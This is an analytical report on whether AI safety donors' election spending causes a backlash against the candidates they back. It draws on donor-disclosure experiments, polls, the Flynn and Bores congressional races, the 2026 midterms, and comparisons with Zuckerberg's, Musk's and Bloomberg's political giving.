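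Open political activity can also reduce trust in people who look like neutral experts. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In a later experiment, people who read about the endorsement trusted both the journal and scientists in general less. The reaction came largely from Donald Trump's supporters. Some AI safety donors fund both laboratories and election campaigns, so they have reason to worry about this. However, readers may distinguish between a journal that endorses a candidate and a laboratory that merely shares a donor with a super PAC.

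### Donors behind attack advertisements

Campaign advertisements allow cleaner tests, because researchers can show everyone the same advertisement and change only what they say about its sponsor. Voters tend to punish a candidate who attacks a rival. In three experiments of this kind, *Attacks without Consequence* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) found that the candidate benefits if a party runs the attack instead, and benefits more if an outside group does. This helps explain why super PACs with bland names are so useful.

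In 2013 the same two researchers had tested how voters react when they learn more about such a group. They showed people an attack on a candidate by a group nobody had heard of and told some of them about its donors. Those who were told were more supportive of the attacked candidate, according to the abstract posted on Election Law Blog. The researchers' explanation was that voters may discount a group's claims once they know whose interests are behind them.

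But Raw Story (2013) reported that the advertisement lost more of its persuasive effect among people who read a news article about the group keeping its donors secret than among people who learned who the top donors were. Dowling and Wichowsky suggested that fear of this reaction might be one reason several companies had stopped making political contributions or begun disclosing them voluntarily.

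Donors' wealth may matter less than critics assume. In an experiment published in 2015, political scientists compared the same attack ad from a group with small donors and a group with large donors. When viewers were told nothing about the donors, the unknown group's ad was more effective than a candidate's. News reports or on-screen statements about the donors removed that advantage, but the group with small donors did no better than the group with large ones.

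This suggests that large donations can cause almost no additional loss of trust. But the group was fictional, and its donors did not have the reputation of a Facebook co-founder or an AI company. They also had not faced years of hostile news coverage.

Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, ran a larger test with 2,020 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone read about an invented state senate race and watched a professionally made ad attacking the incumbent, Mike Erickson. Only the ad's closing statement varied. One version named the sponsor as USA Forward, and another added that the group does not disclose its donors. A third listed the top donors, including a man who had given $3 million and a company that had given $2.7 million. Other viewers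 saw a version sponsored by Erickson's opponent or one with no sponsor.

The attack advertisement lowered Erickson's average rating by more than one point on a five-point scale, whichever closing statement it carried, and only 16% of viewers said they would vote for him. He did slightly better among people who saw the list of donors. In voting intention, that version differed significantly only from the one that admitted to anonymous donors, and in ratings it did not differ significantly from the version with no sponsor. Naming millionaire donors therefore weakened the attack a little at most. The advertisement complained about "special interests", which may have made all viewers think about outside money and hidden part of the effect of naming donors.

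Admitting that USA Forward kept its donors secret did not weaken the attack, which seems to contradict the 2013 result. The results probably differ because people in 2013 read a whole news article about the secrecy, while those in 2016 got only a few words at the end of an advertisement. Dowling and colleagues suspected that their statement was too subtle for the average voter. If so, whether people get angry about hidden donors depends on someone presenting the secrecy as a scandal, and a safety group that hides its donors may lose nothing until a journalist or an opponent does so.

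### Candidates and their backers

The source of a candidate's money can also change what voters think of the candidate. *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Candidate Funding Sources and Voter Evaluations* reports two survey experiments in which people preferred a candidate who got most contributions from individuals to one who got most from interest groups. The results do not settle how people would regard a very rich individual who gives through a committee.

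Researchers ran a more precise test in 2015 with 504 people, who each rated two invented candidates in their own party's primary for a state senate seat. Half of them saw grades from a group of nonpartisan transparency advocates. One candidate got a C because outside groups that supported her kept their donors anonymous. The other got an A because she and her supporters disclosed more than the law requires. On a 100-point scale, the grades lowered the first candidate's favourability and people's likelihood of voting for her by about 9 points each, and raised both measures for her rival by between 4 and 5.

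The first candidate took this loss even though other people had hidden the donors. Politicians whom Public First supports could be in the same position, since they do not control how it raises its money. But a bad grade from neutral experts is a strong signal in itself, so some of the 9 points may be due to the grade rather than the secrecy.

In a more realistic follow-up in 2019, 1,490 people chose between pairs of primary candidates who differed in their policies, experience and abilities as well as their finances. People chose a candidate who discouraged support from groups with anonymous donors about 6 percentage points more often than one who had such support. The gain was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and came mostly from people who followed political news closely. It mostly persisted when people disagreed with the candidate about immigration or sex education. People chose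 candidates who had broken the disclosure rules, for example by missing a filing deadline, 12 points less often.

Party loyalty is harder to overcome. In another experiment, 390 people chose between candidates for governor. Half saw only each campaign's finances, and they avoided candidates with large average donations or with most of their money from a single donor. The single-donor case is the closest any of these tests came to a billionaire backer. The other half also saw each candidate's party, ideology and experience, and for them nearly all the effects of money were too small to distinguish from zero. Labelling the largest donor's identity as undisclosed made no significant difference, even to people who saw only the finances.

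When people knew the candidates' parties, the one financial fact that still mattered was whether candidates raised most of their money within the state. People preferred those who did, although this preference was about a third as strong as when they didn't know the parties. The same people also preferred in-state funding when they voted on ballot proposals. Voters in Iowa or Colorado may therefore resent AI safety donors from California as outsiders, whatever they think about wealth or AI, and they may resent the donors' Silicon Valley opponents for the same reason.

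The two sets of results are compatible because candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters need another way to choose between them. Samuel Rhodes and colleagues (2019) found that support from dark money still hurts candidates in general elections, but less than in primaries, and that party matters more. Attacks on a candidate's donors should therefore do the most damage in primaries, which often decide who goes to Congress in safe districts.

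There is some evidence from real votes too. After the 1976 election, the Federal Election Commission audited campaigns at random, and incumbents whose audits exposed violations lost support at the next election. Because the audits were random, this is good evidence that the findings themselves caused the loss. But the evidence concerns broken rules, and most of the spending that critics hold against safety donors is legal.

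### Polls about AI money

Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI money is unpopular, but campaigners paid for some of them. Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, reported a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that wants to hold AI companies accountable. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate if they learned the candidate had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. Landymore did not give the question's exact wording.

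Guardrails Action had an interest in this result. It is connected to Guardrails Alliance, which was about to spend $1.2 million against candidates backed by the AI industry, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). The alliance's political director said the survey had found AI super PACs more toxic than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC. A finding like that helps the group raise money and scare candidates away from its opponents.

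Even an impartial pollster would get an exaggerated answer to this kind of question, because people hear one unflattering fact about a candidate and are invited to disapprove without being told the candidate's party or opponent. The experiment with candidates for governor shows how much the answers can change when people have that information. A quarter of the voters in the Guardrails survey also said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres, but that answer is about policy and shows little about how they regard donors.

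The phrase "AI super PAC" is also ambiguous, since it could mean Leading the Future, Public First or both. Even specialists do not always separate the two. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts both OpenAI and Anthropic as part of "Big AI", whose companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups. If a watchdog that studies political money puts Anthropic's gifts in the same category as its opponents', many voters will too.

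In November 2025, Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, asked 2,257 likely voters whether they "trust or distrust the technology companies developing AI systems to adequately prioritize safety". It found that 70% distrusted them and 12% trusted them (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). Distrust was lower among Republicans (58%) than among Democrats (78%).

The question was about companies' conduct, not their donations, but the answers suggest that Anthropic's name could hurt the groups it funds. However, people often find speakers more credible when they argue against their own interests, and Anthropic is asking for rules that would bind it. Which reaction is stronger probably depends on whether people believe the charge that the rules would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. Moskovitz has a similar problem, because his giving looks disinterested until an opponent mentions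 his investment in Anthropic.

The most neutral sponsor was Politico, which commissioned a survey of 2,035 adults in April 2026. The polling firm is also called Public First but is separate from the safety donors' network. *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* (Doherty, Goodman, Piper and colleagues, 2026) described broad public scepticism about both AI and cryptocurrency. According to TokenPost, about 41% of respondents thought special interest groups had too much power in American politics, while 23% thought their influence was about right.

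Politico's pollsters also distinguished between groups by their aims, and TokenPost reported that people were less likely to support a candidate aligned with groups seeking weaker AI rules than one who favoured stricter oversight. This is encouraging for safety donors because it suggests that voters care about the purpose of the money as well as its source, although it cannot show that people object less to spending by donors they agree with. People who want stricter rules would prefer the second candidate even if nobody had mentioned money.

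### From experiments to real campaigns

In all of these experiments, the researchers showed people the funding information, but most voters never see it. At least seven congressional candidates in Texas had received more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked super PACs by April 2026, according to Texas Tribune (2026). The groups used names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and ran advertisements that did not mention AI. Anyone who saw one would have had to search federal filings to find out who had paid for it.

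Anonymity may even help a group. Dowling and colleagues cite figures from 2014, when non-profits that did not disclose their donors were on the winning side in 63% of the state races they spent on, compared with just under half for all independent groups. Those non-profits may have picked easier races, but nothing in the figures suggests that secrecy hurt them much. It probably does little harm as long as opponents don't spend money telling voters about it.

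Officials and journalists are the main audience for much of what safety donors fund in Washington, and they are much more likely than voters to know who pays for a think tank or a policy fellowship. But the experiments recruited students and members of the public. A senator's adviser might discount a report more heavily than those participants would, because of long experience with lobbyists, or might ignore the funding because they can judge the arguments directly.

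Timing also limits what the experiments can show. Dowling and colleagues asked for people's opinions straight after the advertisement, but voters may forget both the sponsor and the message weeks before they vote. In some psychology experiments, people remembered a claim for longer than its untrustworthy source, so the claim became more persuasive with time. The effect does not always appear, but where it does, an immediate measurement would overstate the lasting damage from a donor's bad reputation. Repeated attacks on the donor would counteract the effect by reminding people who paid.

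None of these researchers or pollsters tested how people's trust in a message changes when they are told that it came from AI safety donors. A direct test would show the same advertisement for an AI safety law to four randomly chosen groups. One group would be told that Moskovitz had paid for it, another that Anthropic had, and a third that thousands of small donors had. The fourth would be told nothing about the money. The researchers would then ask each group about the law and about safety organisations with other funders, and repeat the questions some weeks later. The comparison with small donors would matter most, because it would isolate the harm done by big money.

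## What happened when safety donors spent heavily on candidates?

Donors with ties to the AI safety movement have twice spent more than $10 million on a single candidate for Congress, in Oregon in 2022 and in New York in 2026. Both candidates lost, and in both races their opponents made an issue of the money. These races come closer than experiments can to showing what happens when a candidate's rivals have months to talk about the candidate's backers.

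### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Carrick Flynn ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th congressional district. He grew up in Oregon but had worked mostly elsewhere, on AI policy and pandemic preparedness, and had never held office. Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Sam Bankman-Fried financed to promote pandemic prevention, spent more than $10 million on him, over 40% of the $24 million it spent in that year's Democratic primaries.

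Flynn's rivals complained that a cryptocurrency billionaire living in the Bahamas was trying to buy a seat in Oregon. Some suspected that Bankman-Fried wanted a friendly vote on cryptocurrency rules, although Flynn said the two had never met. The anger grew when House Majority PAC, a group close to the Democratic leaders in the House, also spent about $1 million on Flynn. The group usually helps Democrats beat Republicans, and several of Flynn's opponents jointly condemned it for taking sides in a Democratic primary. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon also criticised it.

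Andrea Salinas, a state legislator with wide support among local Democrats, won with about 37% of the vote, and Flynn came second with about 18%. The money probably won him votes, since he started out almost unknown and still beat several candidates with long records in local politics. But it also united those candidates against him and made the donor the main issue in a nine-candidate race.

Effective altruists discussed the defeat at length on their online forum. Many thought voters had grown tired of Flynn's advertisements and that the source of the money had become the main story about him. They also blamed his weak local ties, and some suggested the movement should look for candidates who already had a base in their district.

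That last explanation makes the race poor evidence about donors. A newcomer who had rarely voted in Oregon would have struggled against Salinas no matter where the money came from. Protect Our Future also spent at least $1 million on Shontel Brown, an incumbent congresswoman from Ohio, who won her primary that year against a main opponent she had beaten before.

Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed six months after the May 2022 Oregon primary, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Voters knew none of this at the time. They were reacting to a very large sum from a rich stranger, so a donor with a spotless reputation could have met much the same response.

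### The attack on Alex Bores and the money that followed

Alex Bores was a much stronger candidate. He had represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the state legislature since 2023, and several large unions supported him. In 2026 he ran to succeed Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat, in New York's 12th congressional district. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who represents it in Congress.

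Bores was also an author of New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. In a June 2025 poll, 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill. In November 2025, before the governor had signed it, Leading the Future announced that it would try to defeat Bores (Janssen, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, 2026).

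One of the network's first advertisements was about Palantir, a data analysis company where Bores used to work. Palantir had contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, and ICE raids were leading the news at the time. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, predicted that this would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Bores answered that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and sent the network a legal demand to stop. Leading the Future's donors included a co-founder of Palantir.

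At first the attack seemed to help Bores. WNYC's *How Big AI money is shaping the marquee Manhattan congressional primary* suggested that by attacking first, his opponents had helped an obscure candidate and made him look like a champion of AI regulation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved. Calvin is an ally of Bores, and Encode takes money from AI safety donors.

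In February 2026 Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, announced that it would support Bores. By early March the PAC had spent $602,208, while Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million against him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By the primary on 23 June, Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $13.1 million and Leading the Future's affiliate about $8.1 million.

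News reports disagreed on how much money was behind Bores, mostly because they counted different groups. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put it at $19 million, including money from other super PACs, one of them linked to the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Leading the Future claimed the total was $21 million, from five "dark-money" super PACs. "Dark money" is an imprecise label, although it fits some of Public First's money.

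Bores's opponents soon used this support against him. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate in June were about him. The first called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. It came from Think Big, Leading the Future's arm for Democratic races, and technology executives and investors had paid for it. In one of the two ads defending him, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that Trump's biggest donors had funded to destroy Bores.

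Two of Bores's rivals, Micah Lasher and Jack Schlossberg, attacked him over Larsen's support and said he would be a puppet of the cryptocurrency industry. Any damage this did should not be attributed entirely to AI safety money, because Larsen's support would have exposed Bores to the same charge even if Public First had stayed out.

The press increasingly treated the primary as a quarrel between companies. Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, quoted The New York Times calling it an "AI Proxy Fight" and The Wall Street Journal "a Bitter AI War". Six days before the vote, the Associated Press called it a family feud within the AI industry in a headline (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Molly White, a researcher who tracks the technology industry's political money, told KERA News (2026) that the antagonism mirrored the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

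The comparison was unfair in one respect, because Anthropic's own gifts could not go towards elections. But Amodei and several colleagues had given their personal money, and few readers would care about the difference. On the morning of the primary, Janssen's headline was still the older story about an industry trying to defeat a Democrat.

Lasher won with 41,940 votes (38.9%) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9%). Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

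### Why Bores lost

The money spent to rescue Bores's campaign may have weakened his best argument. Until February, he could tell voters that AI executives were attacking him because he had stood up to them. After other people from the AI industry spent even more to support him, Lasher could present himself as the only leading candidate who owed nothing to either side.

The result was close enough for a backlash against Bores's donors to have mattered. Bores would have won if 2,152 people, about 2% of those who voted, had switched to him from Lasher. In experiments, unpopular backers have shifted a larger share of primary voters than that. Bores also did worse than expected on the Upper East Side, his home ground.

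But Lasher was the favourite before most of the money arrived. Transformer reported in March that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave him a large lead. At that point Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent less than 5% of its eventual total. Polls from the following months do not show voters turning away from Bores.

| Dates (2026) | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
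|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
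| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | 20% | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% | 20%, including other candidates |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| 23 June | Result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | |

Interested parties paid for some of these polls. Of the three taken in late February and early March, Public First shared the one with Bores in the lead, Leading the Future shared the one that had him 12 points behind, and the campaign of another candidate, George Conway, commissioned the third. It is therefore safer to compare polls from the same firm than polls from different firms. Bores rose from 11% to 26% in GQR's polls and from 19% to 21% in Hart's, while Lasher rose by 12 points in GQR's and 6 in Hart's. Both men gained as Schlossberg lost support and undecided voters chose a candidate.

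Between Emerson's May poll and the primary, when the advertising was heaviest and the stories about a proxy war appeared, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 17. If the stories had badly hurt Bores, undecided voters should have gone to Lasher by a wide margin, but they split almost evenly. The polls cannot rule out a smaller loss, because Emerson's margin of error was nearly five points and the advertising may have won back votes that Bores lost because of the stories.

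Lasher had advantages that explain his lead even without a backlash. He was endorsed by Nadler, by Hochul, the governor who had signed the RAISE Act, and by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who also gave $10 million to support him. He inherited Nadler's base on the Upper West Side, whose voters had helped Nadler beat a congresswoman from the Upper East Side in 2022. Lasher led with Bloomberg's money behind him, so Manhattan Democrats did not reject every candidate backed by a billionaire, though they knew Bloomberg far better than Larsen or Amodei.

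Voters also had little reason to choose between Bores and Lasher on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. When a New Yorker writer asked Bores to name a policy on which they disagreed, he could not. Someone who liked the RAISE Act could therefore vote for Lasher because of Nadler's endorsement without giving up anything on AI policy. In a national survey that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance.

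The effect of the Palantir attack is harder to judge. It targeted Democrats who were furious with ICE, and it began months before the vote. Bores's support held steady or grew after the first advertisements, but it might have grown faster without them. Leading the Future did not claim to have beaten him. Calvin took its silence as an admission that it had not, but the network also had little to celebrate because a co-sponsor of the same law had just won.

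Without the safety donors, Bores would probably have lost by more. His own campaign had raised less than $3.7 million by early June, while Leading the Future's $8.1 million, Bloomberg's $10 million and the $2.6 million in Lasher's campaign account added up to almost $21 million, nearly six times as much. The $19 million from outside groups brought the two sides about level. Without that support, Bores could have presented himself more credibly as standing up to the industry, but he would have had much less money to spread that message.

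Public First might have helped Bores more by spending less. The first few million dollars allowed him to answer the attacks, but the last few million bought advertisements for voters who had already seen many of them, and made it easier to describe the race as AI companies fighting over a seat in Manhattan. Nobody can say at what point the spending began to do more harm than good, but Public First did not need to outspend Leading the Future by $5 million to keep Bores on the air.

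The defeat hurt the safety donors less in policy than in money and standing. Manhattan still sent a supporter of AI regulation to Congress. But Jobs and Democracy PAC's $13.1 million was more than half of what Public First's three super PACs spent in the 2026 elections, and the winner had publicly put Public First's backers on the same level as OpenAI's. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

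### Other primaries

No other primary drew as much money from both networks. Public First's committees had spent $16.6 million nationwide by late June, including on races in North Carolina, Texas and Utah, according to KERA News.

Safety donors had a clear success a week after Bores lost, when Manny Rutinel won the Democratic primary in Colorado's 8th district. Public First Action's money had gone through Latino Victory Fund and stayed hidden until after the vote, so nobody could attack Rutinel for it during the race. The two candidates faced different opponents in very different districts, and Leading the Future had not spent months attacking Rutinel, so the results don't show that hidden money works better than visible money.

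The industry's network also had successes. In Texas, its Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a former lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC. Gober won the nomination for an open seat, and the Texas Tribune wrote that the advertisement helped him win. He might have won without it, since he already had strong connections in the party.

Some candidates did well by running against technology money. In Illinois, La Shawn Ford, who had supported state rules for AI and cryptocurrency, won a congressional primary even though cryptocurrency super PACs spent $2.5 million to stop him. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had refused to drop an AI transparency bill under pressure from the White House. He denounced AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state senate and won in June. Axios concluded from that week's results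 that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic.

### The industry changes tactics

Leading the Future had borrowed its method of punishing opponents and rewarding friends from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. After New York, it rewarded friends much more than it punished opponents.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) compared federal spending records with independent ratings of how close each race was. The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly on uncertain races, and $21.3 million of it was for or against Bores. But by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in the bank, according to *Leading the Future AI Super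 PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes Sledge's findings.

Observers told Sledge that the companies had discovered how unpopular they were. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, said the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres and AI that might take people's jobs. This is plausible because a candidate in a close race has the most to lose from an unpopular backer.

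The retreat from close races does not by itself prove that AI money had become a liability for candidates. A super PAC that wants favours from the next Congress gains little by angering a candidate who may well win, and in 2026 most forecasters expected Democrats to do well. Money for a safe incumbent buys goodwill at almost no risk. Public First's committees also avoided contested races in the autumn, even though their cause was more popular.

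Leading the Future also made its spending harder to trace by routing more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future's leaders may have feared a hostile reaction most when voters could see who was paying.

Guardrails Alliance, the populist group, instead made AI money its main subject. It campaigned against industry-backed candidates by telling voters about that backing. Landymore reported that Charles Blaettler, the group's political director, said AI money brought together several of people's anxieties about the technology. The group could make this argument more easily than Public First because no AI company's staff were prominent among its donors.

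Its success would both help and hurt other safety donors. The more voters dislike "AI super PACs" in general, the riskier it becomes for a candidate to accept help from Public First. Bores had already shown how quickly opponents can redirect the phrase.

### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), opposition to data centres helped shape several important races, and the industry's super PACs struggled to turn money into victories. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day.

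Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline", as Stan reported in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026). The network spent about $10 million in total on the general election, with most of the rest going to safe seats, and had just over $20 million at the end of the year.

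The race is better evidence that AI infrastructure was unpopular than that voters punished Graham for her donors. The nickname was about data centres, and voters who disliked them had reason to oppose her even if she had received no money from Leading the Future. South Carolina usually elects Republicans, but Andrews also had a strong national swing to the Democrats in her favour.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was less flattering than that suggests. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. Since the two networks were on opposite sides of AI regulation, the candidates' party is a likelier cause of these losses than their donors.

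By then even some people in the industry had lost faith in the strategy. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He had an interest in saying so, because OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's biggest donors and the association had embarrassed the company.

### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

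The high success rate therefore came mostly from choosing candidates who were going to win anyway. A committee could reach 100% by sending $1,000 to each of the members of Congress in the safest seats, without changing any result. Even the record in competitive races does not measure the effect of the money, because nobody knows how many of those 10 winners would have lost without it.

The same problem can make effective spending look useless. A donor who helps only candidates in serious trouble will see most of them lose, even if the money helps every one of them. Bores came under an expensive attack before Public First spent anything to support him. A list of wins and losses counts his defeat as a failure, although the money may well have narrowed the margin.

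Lists can also count a race as a success when the spender's policy goal was not met. White's tracker of technology money, published in the newsletter Citation Needed, marks a super PAC's goal as achieved if the candidate it supported won or the one it opposed lost. By that rule, Leading the Future succeeded in New York's 12th district, even though the seat went to another sponsor of the law the group had objected to. The tracker also uses race ratings from late October, after months of spending had affected some of them.

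Combined figures are even harder to interpret. The morning after the election, White reported that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. But cryptocurrency groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million in that count, including most of the money in the most expensive defeat, an Ohio Senate race. The $79 million of AI spending came from both networks, so it combines money from donors with opposing goals.

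A fairer test would compare each result with what forecasters expected before a super PAC entered the race, adjusting for the national swing. Prediction markets allow a rough version of this test for the New York primary. They favoured Lasher in March, when safety donors had spent little, and he won by four points in June. The spending could have helped Bores modestly, had no effect, or caused a small backlash, and one race is not enough to tell which.

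These donors were also spending to influence legislators, not only to win votes. Kovacevich thought Leading the Future wanted legislators to fear writing a law like the RAISE Act, while Public First wanted them to expect help if they did. Bores's narrow defeat could support either the fear or the expectation of help, but politicians who looked at his race would also have noticed that the winner had taken the same position on AI without needing a super PAC from either network.

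## What happened to other causes whose rich donors became the story?

Most AI safety donors are new to elections, so the lasting effects of their spending are still hard to see. Other causes have had famous donors for longer. Some of those donors provoked laws or investigations years after they gave, while others got much of what they wanted.

### Zuckerberg and Chan's election grants

In autumn 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and his wife Priscilla Chan gave about $350 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life, a non-profit that passed the money on to local election offices. Another $50 million from the couple went to state election officials. The pandemic had made elections more expensive to run, and the local offices used the money to hire poll workers, handle more postal ballots and buy masks.

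The center gave money to every eligible office that applied, but Democratic areas applied more often. *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?* (Lal and Thompson, 2024) found that the center funded about 65% of counties where Hillary Clinton had won three quarters of the two-party vote in 2016, and about 30% of counties where Donald Trump had won that share. Opponents called the grants "Zuck Bucks", and a complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleged that they were secretly meant to help Joe Biden.

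Lal and Thompson compared counties that received grants with counties that did not but had similar election results and turnout before 2020. They estimated that a grant raised the Democratic share of the vote by 0.03 to 0.36 percentage points, probably too little to have changed who won the presidency. The typical grant was only about 81 cents per adult, in a county that would normally spend about $8 per eligible voter on elections. The researchers calculated that even if extra staff cut the average wait to vote by ten minutes, turnout would rise by less than 0.2 points.

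Critics thought the size of the grants mattered more than the number of counties that got them. RealClearInvestigations (2022) described a study by two of these critics, Doyle and Oliver, who found that Republican areas were far more likely to get less than $50,000, too little to change how they ran an election. This is a fair objection to defending the grants by counting Republican recipients. But Lal and Thompson found no sign of large effects in the counties that got relatively large grants. Their main analysis left out ten states where towns run elections, including Michigan, though a separate test in Wisconsin gave similar results.

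No state banned or limited private money for election offices before 2021, but 24 had done so by the end of 2022. At least 29 had by August 2025, according to Tan, Yoder and colleagues (2025), whose employer, the Center for Election Innovation & Research, had distributed the grants to state officials. Ballotpedia's *Laws governing the private funding of elections* shows that when the 29 states acted, Republicans controlled the governorship and the legislature in 22 of them, and the parties shared power in the other seven.

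Some supporters of the bans objected to private funding whether or not it affected votes. Rick Esenberg, whose conservative legal group backed Wisconsin's ban, said it "creates an appearance of impropriety" in a function that has to be neutral. In Louisiana, 73% of voters approved a similar ban, but Michigan's voters protected private grants in their constitution.

The bans hurt election offices as well as donors. In Montana, an official who accepts a forbidden gift can go to prison for up to ten years. Pennsylvania created public grants when it banned private ones, but Tan and colleagues found that only a few states had provided replacement funding. Zuckerberg did not repeat the gift in 2024. He told House Republicans that he wanted to be neutral and not even appear to play a role.

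The policy fellowships that AI safety donors fund in Washington are the closest equivalent. They also bring private money into a public institution on terms the funder describes as neutral. A hostile Congress could ban privately paid staff without showing that any fellow had done something wrong, and the ban would also hurt fellowship programmes unrelated to AI safety.

### Musk in Wisconsin

Elon Musk and groups connected to him spent more than $20 million in 2025 to help Brad Schimel, a conservative judge, win a seat on the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The race decided whether liberals kept their majority there, and it cost more than $100 million, a record for an American judicial election. Musk had already spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump, and was leading the new administration's effort to cut federal agencies. Two days before the Wisconsin vote, he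 handed out two $1 million cheques to voters at a rally.

Schimel's opponent, Susan Crawford, campaigned against Musk as much as against Schimel. She won by 10 points in a state that Trump had carried by less than one point five months earlier. Her margin does not by itself show a large backlash, because the liberal candidate had won the previous race for the court, in 2023, by 11 points without Musk on the other side. Schimel and Crawford each received well over 200,000 more votes than their counterparts in 2023, so Musk may have brought out supporters and opponents in similar numbers.

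Another race on the same ballot provides a little evidence of a penalty. The conservative-backed candidate for state schools superintendent, whom Musk had not made famous, lost to the Democrats' preferred candidate by only about 6 points, a slightly smaller margin than Schimel's loss. The two contests differed in other ways, and an effect of this size would not have decided Schimel's race.

Crawford's side also had billionaires. George Soros gave $2 million and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois gave $1.5 million to the state Democratic Party, which supported her. Republicans tried to make an issue of this but had less success, perhaps because these donors gave much less and kept a low profile.

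The liberals kept their majority. Musk said in May that he would spend a lot less on politics, but by the end of June he was giving millions to Republican committees again. In the New York primary, Alex Bores's rivals likewise used his backers as an argument against him. But few Manhattan voters knew who Dario Amodei was, whereas nearly every voter in Wisconsin already had an opinion of Musk when the race began.

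### Bloomberg and gun control

In 2013 Colorado's Democratic legislature required background checks for nearly all gun sales and banned ammunition magazines that hold more than 15 rounds. Gun owners responded by forcing two state senators into recall elections, in which voters can remove a politician before their term ends. Michael Bloomberg, then the mayor of New York, gave $350,000 to defend the senators. Their opponents told voters that a New York billionaire was interfering in Colorado, and both lost.

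John Morse, the president of the state senate, lost by a few hundred votes. A court ruling had prevented the usual voting by mail, which probably reduced turnout among Democrats, so he might have lost even if Bloomberg had given nothing. Democrats won both seats back the next year, and the laws stayed in force.

Bloomberg increased his giving in 2014, promising $50 million for Everytown for Gun Safety, a new organisation that combined his coalition of mayors with Moms Demand Action. Shannon Watts, a mother of five in Indiana, had started Moms Demand Action as a volunteer network after the massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School. In November 2014, voters in Washington State approved background checks. Nevada's voters narrowly did the same in 2016, but Maine's voters rejected them that year after a campaign in which opponents complained about Bloomberg's money.

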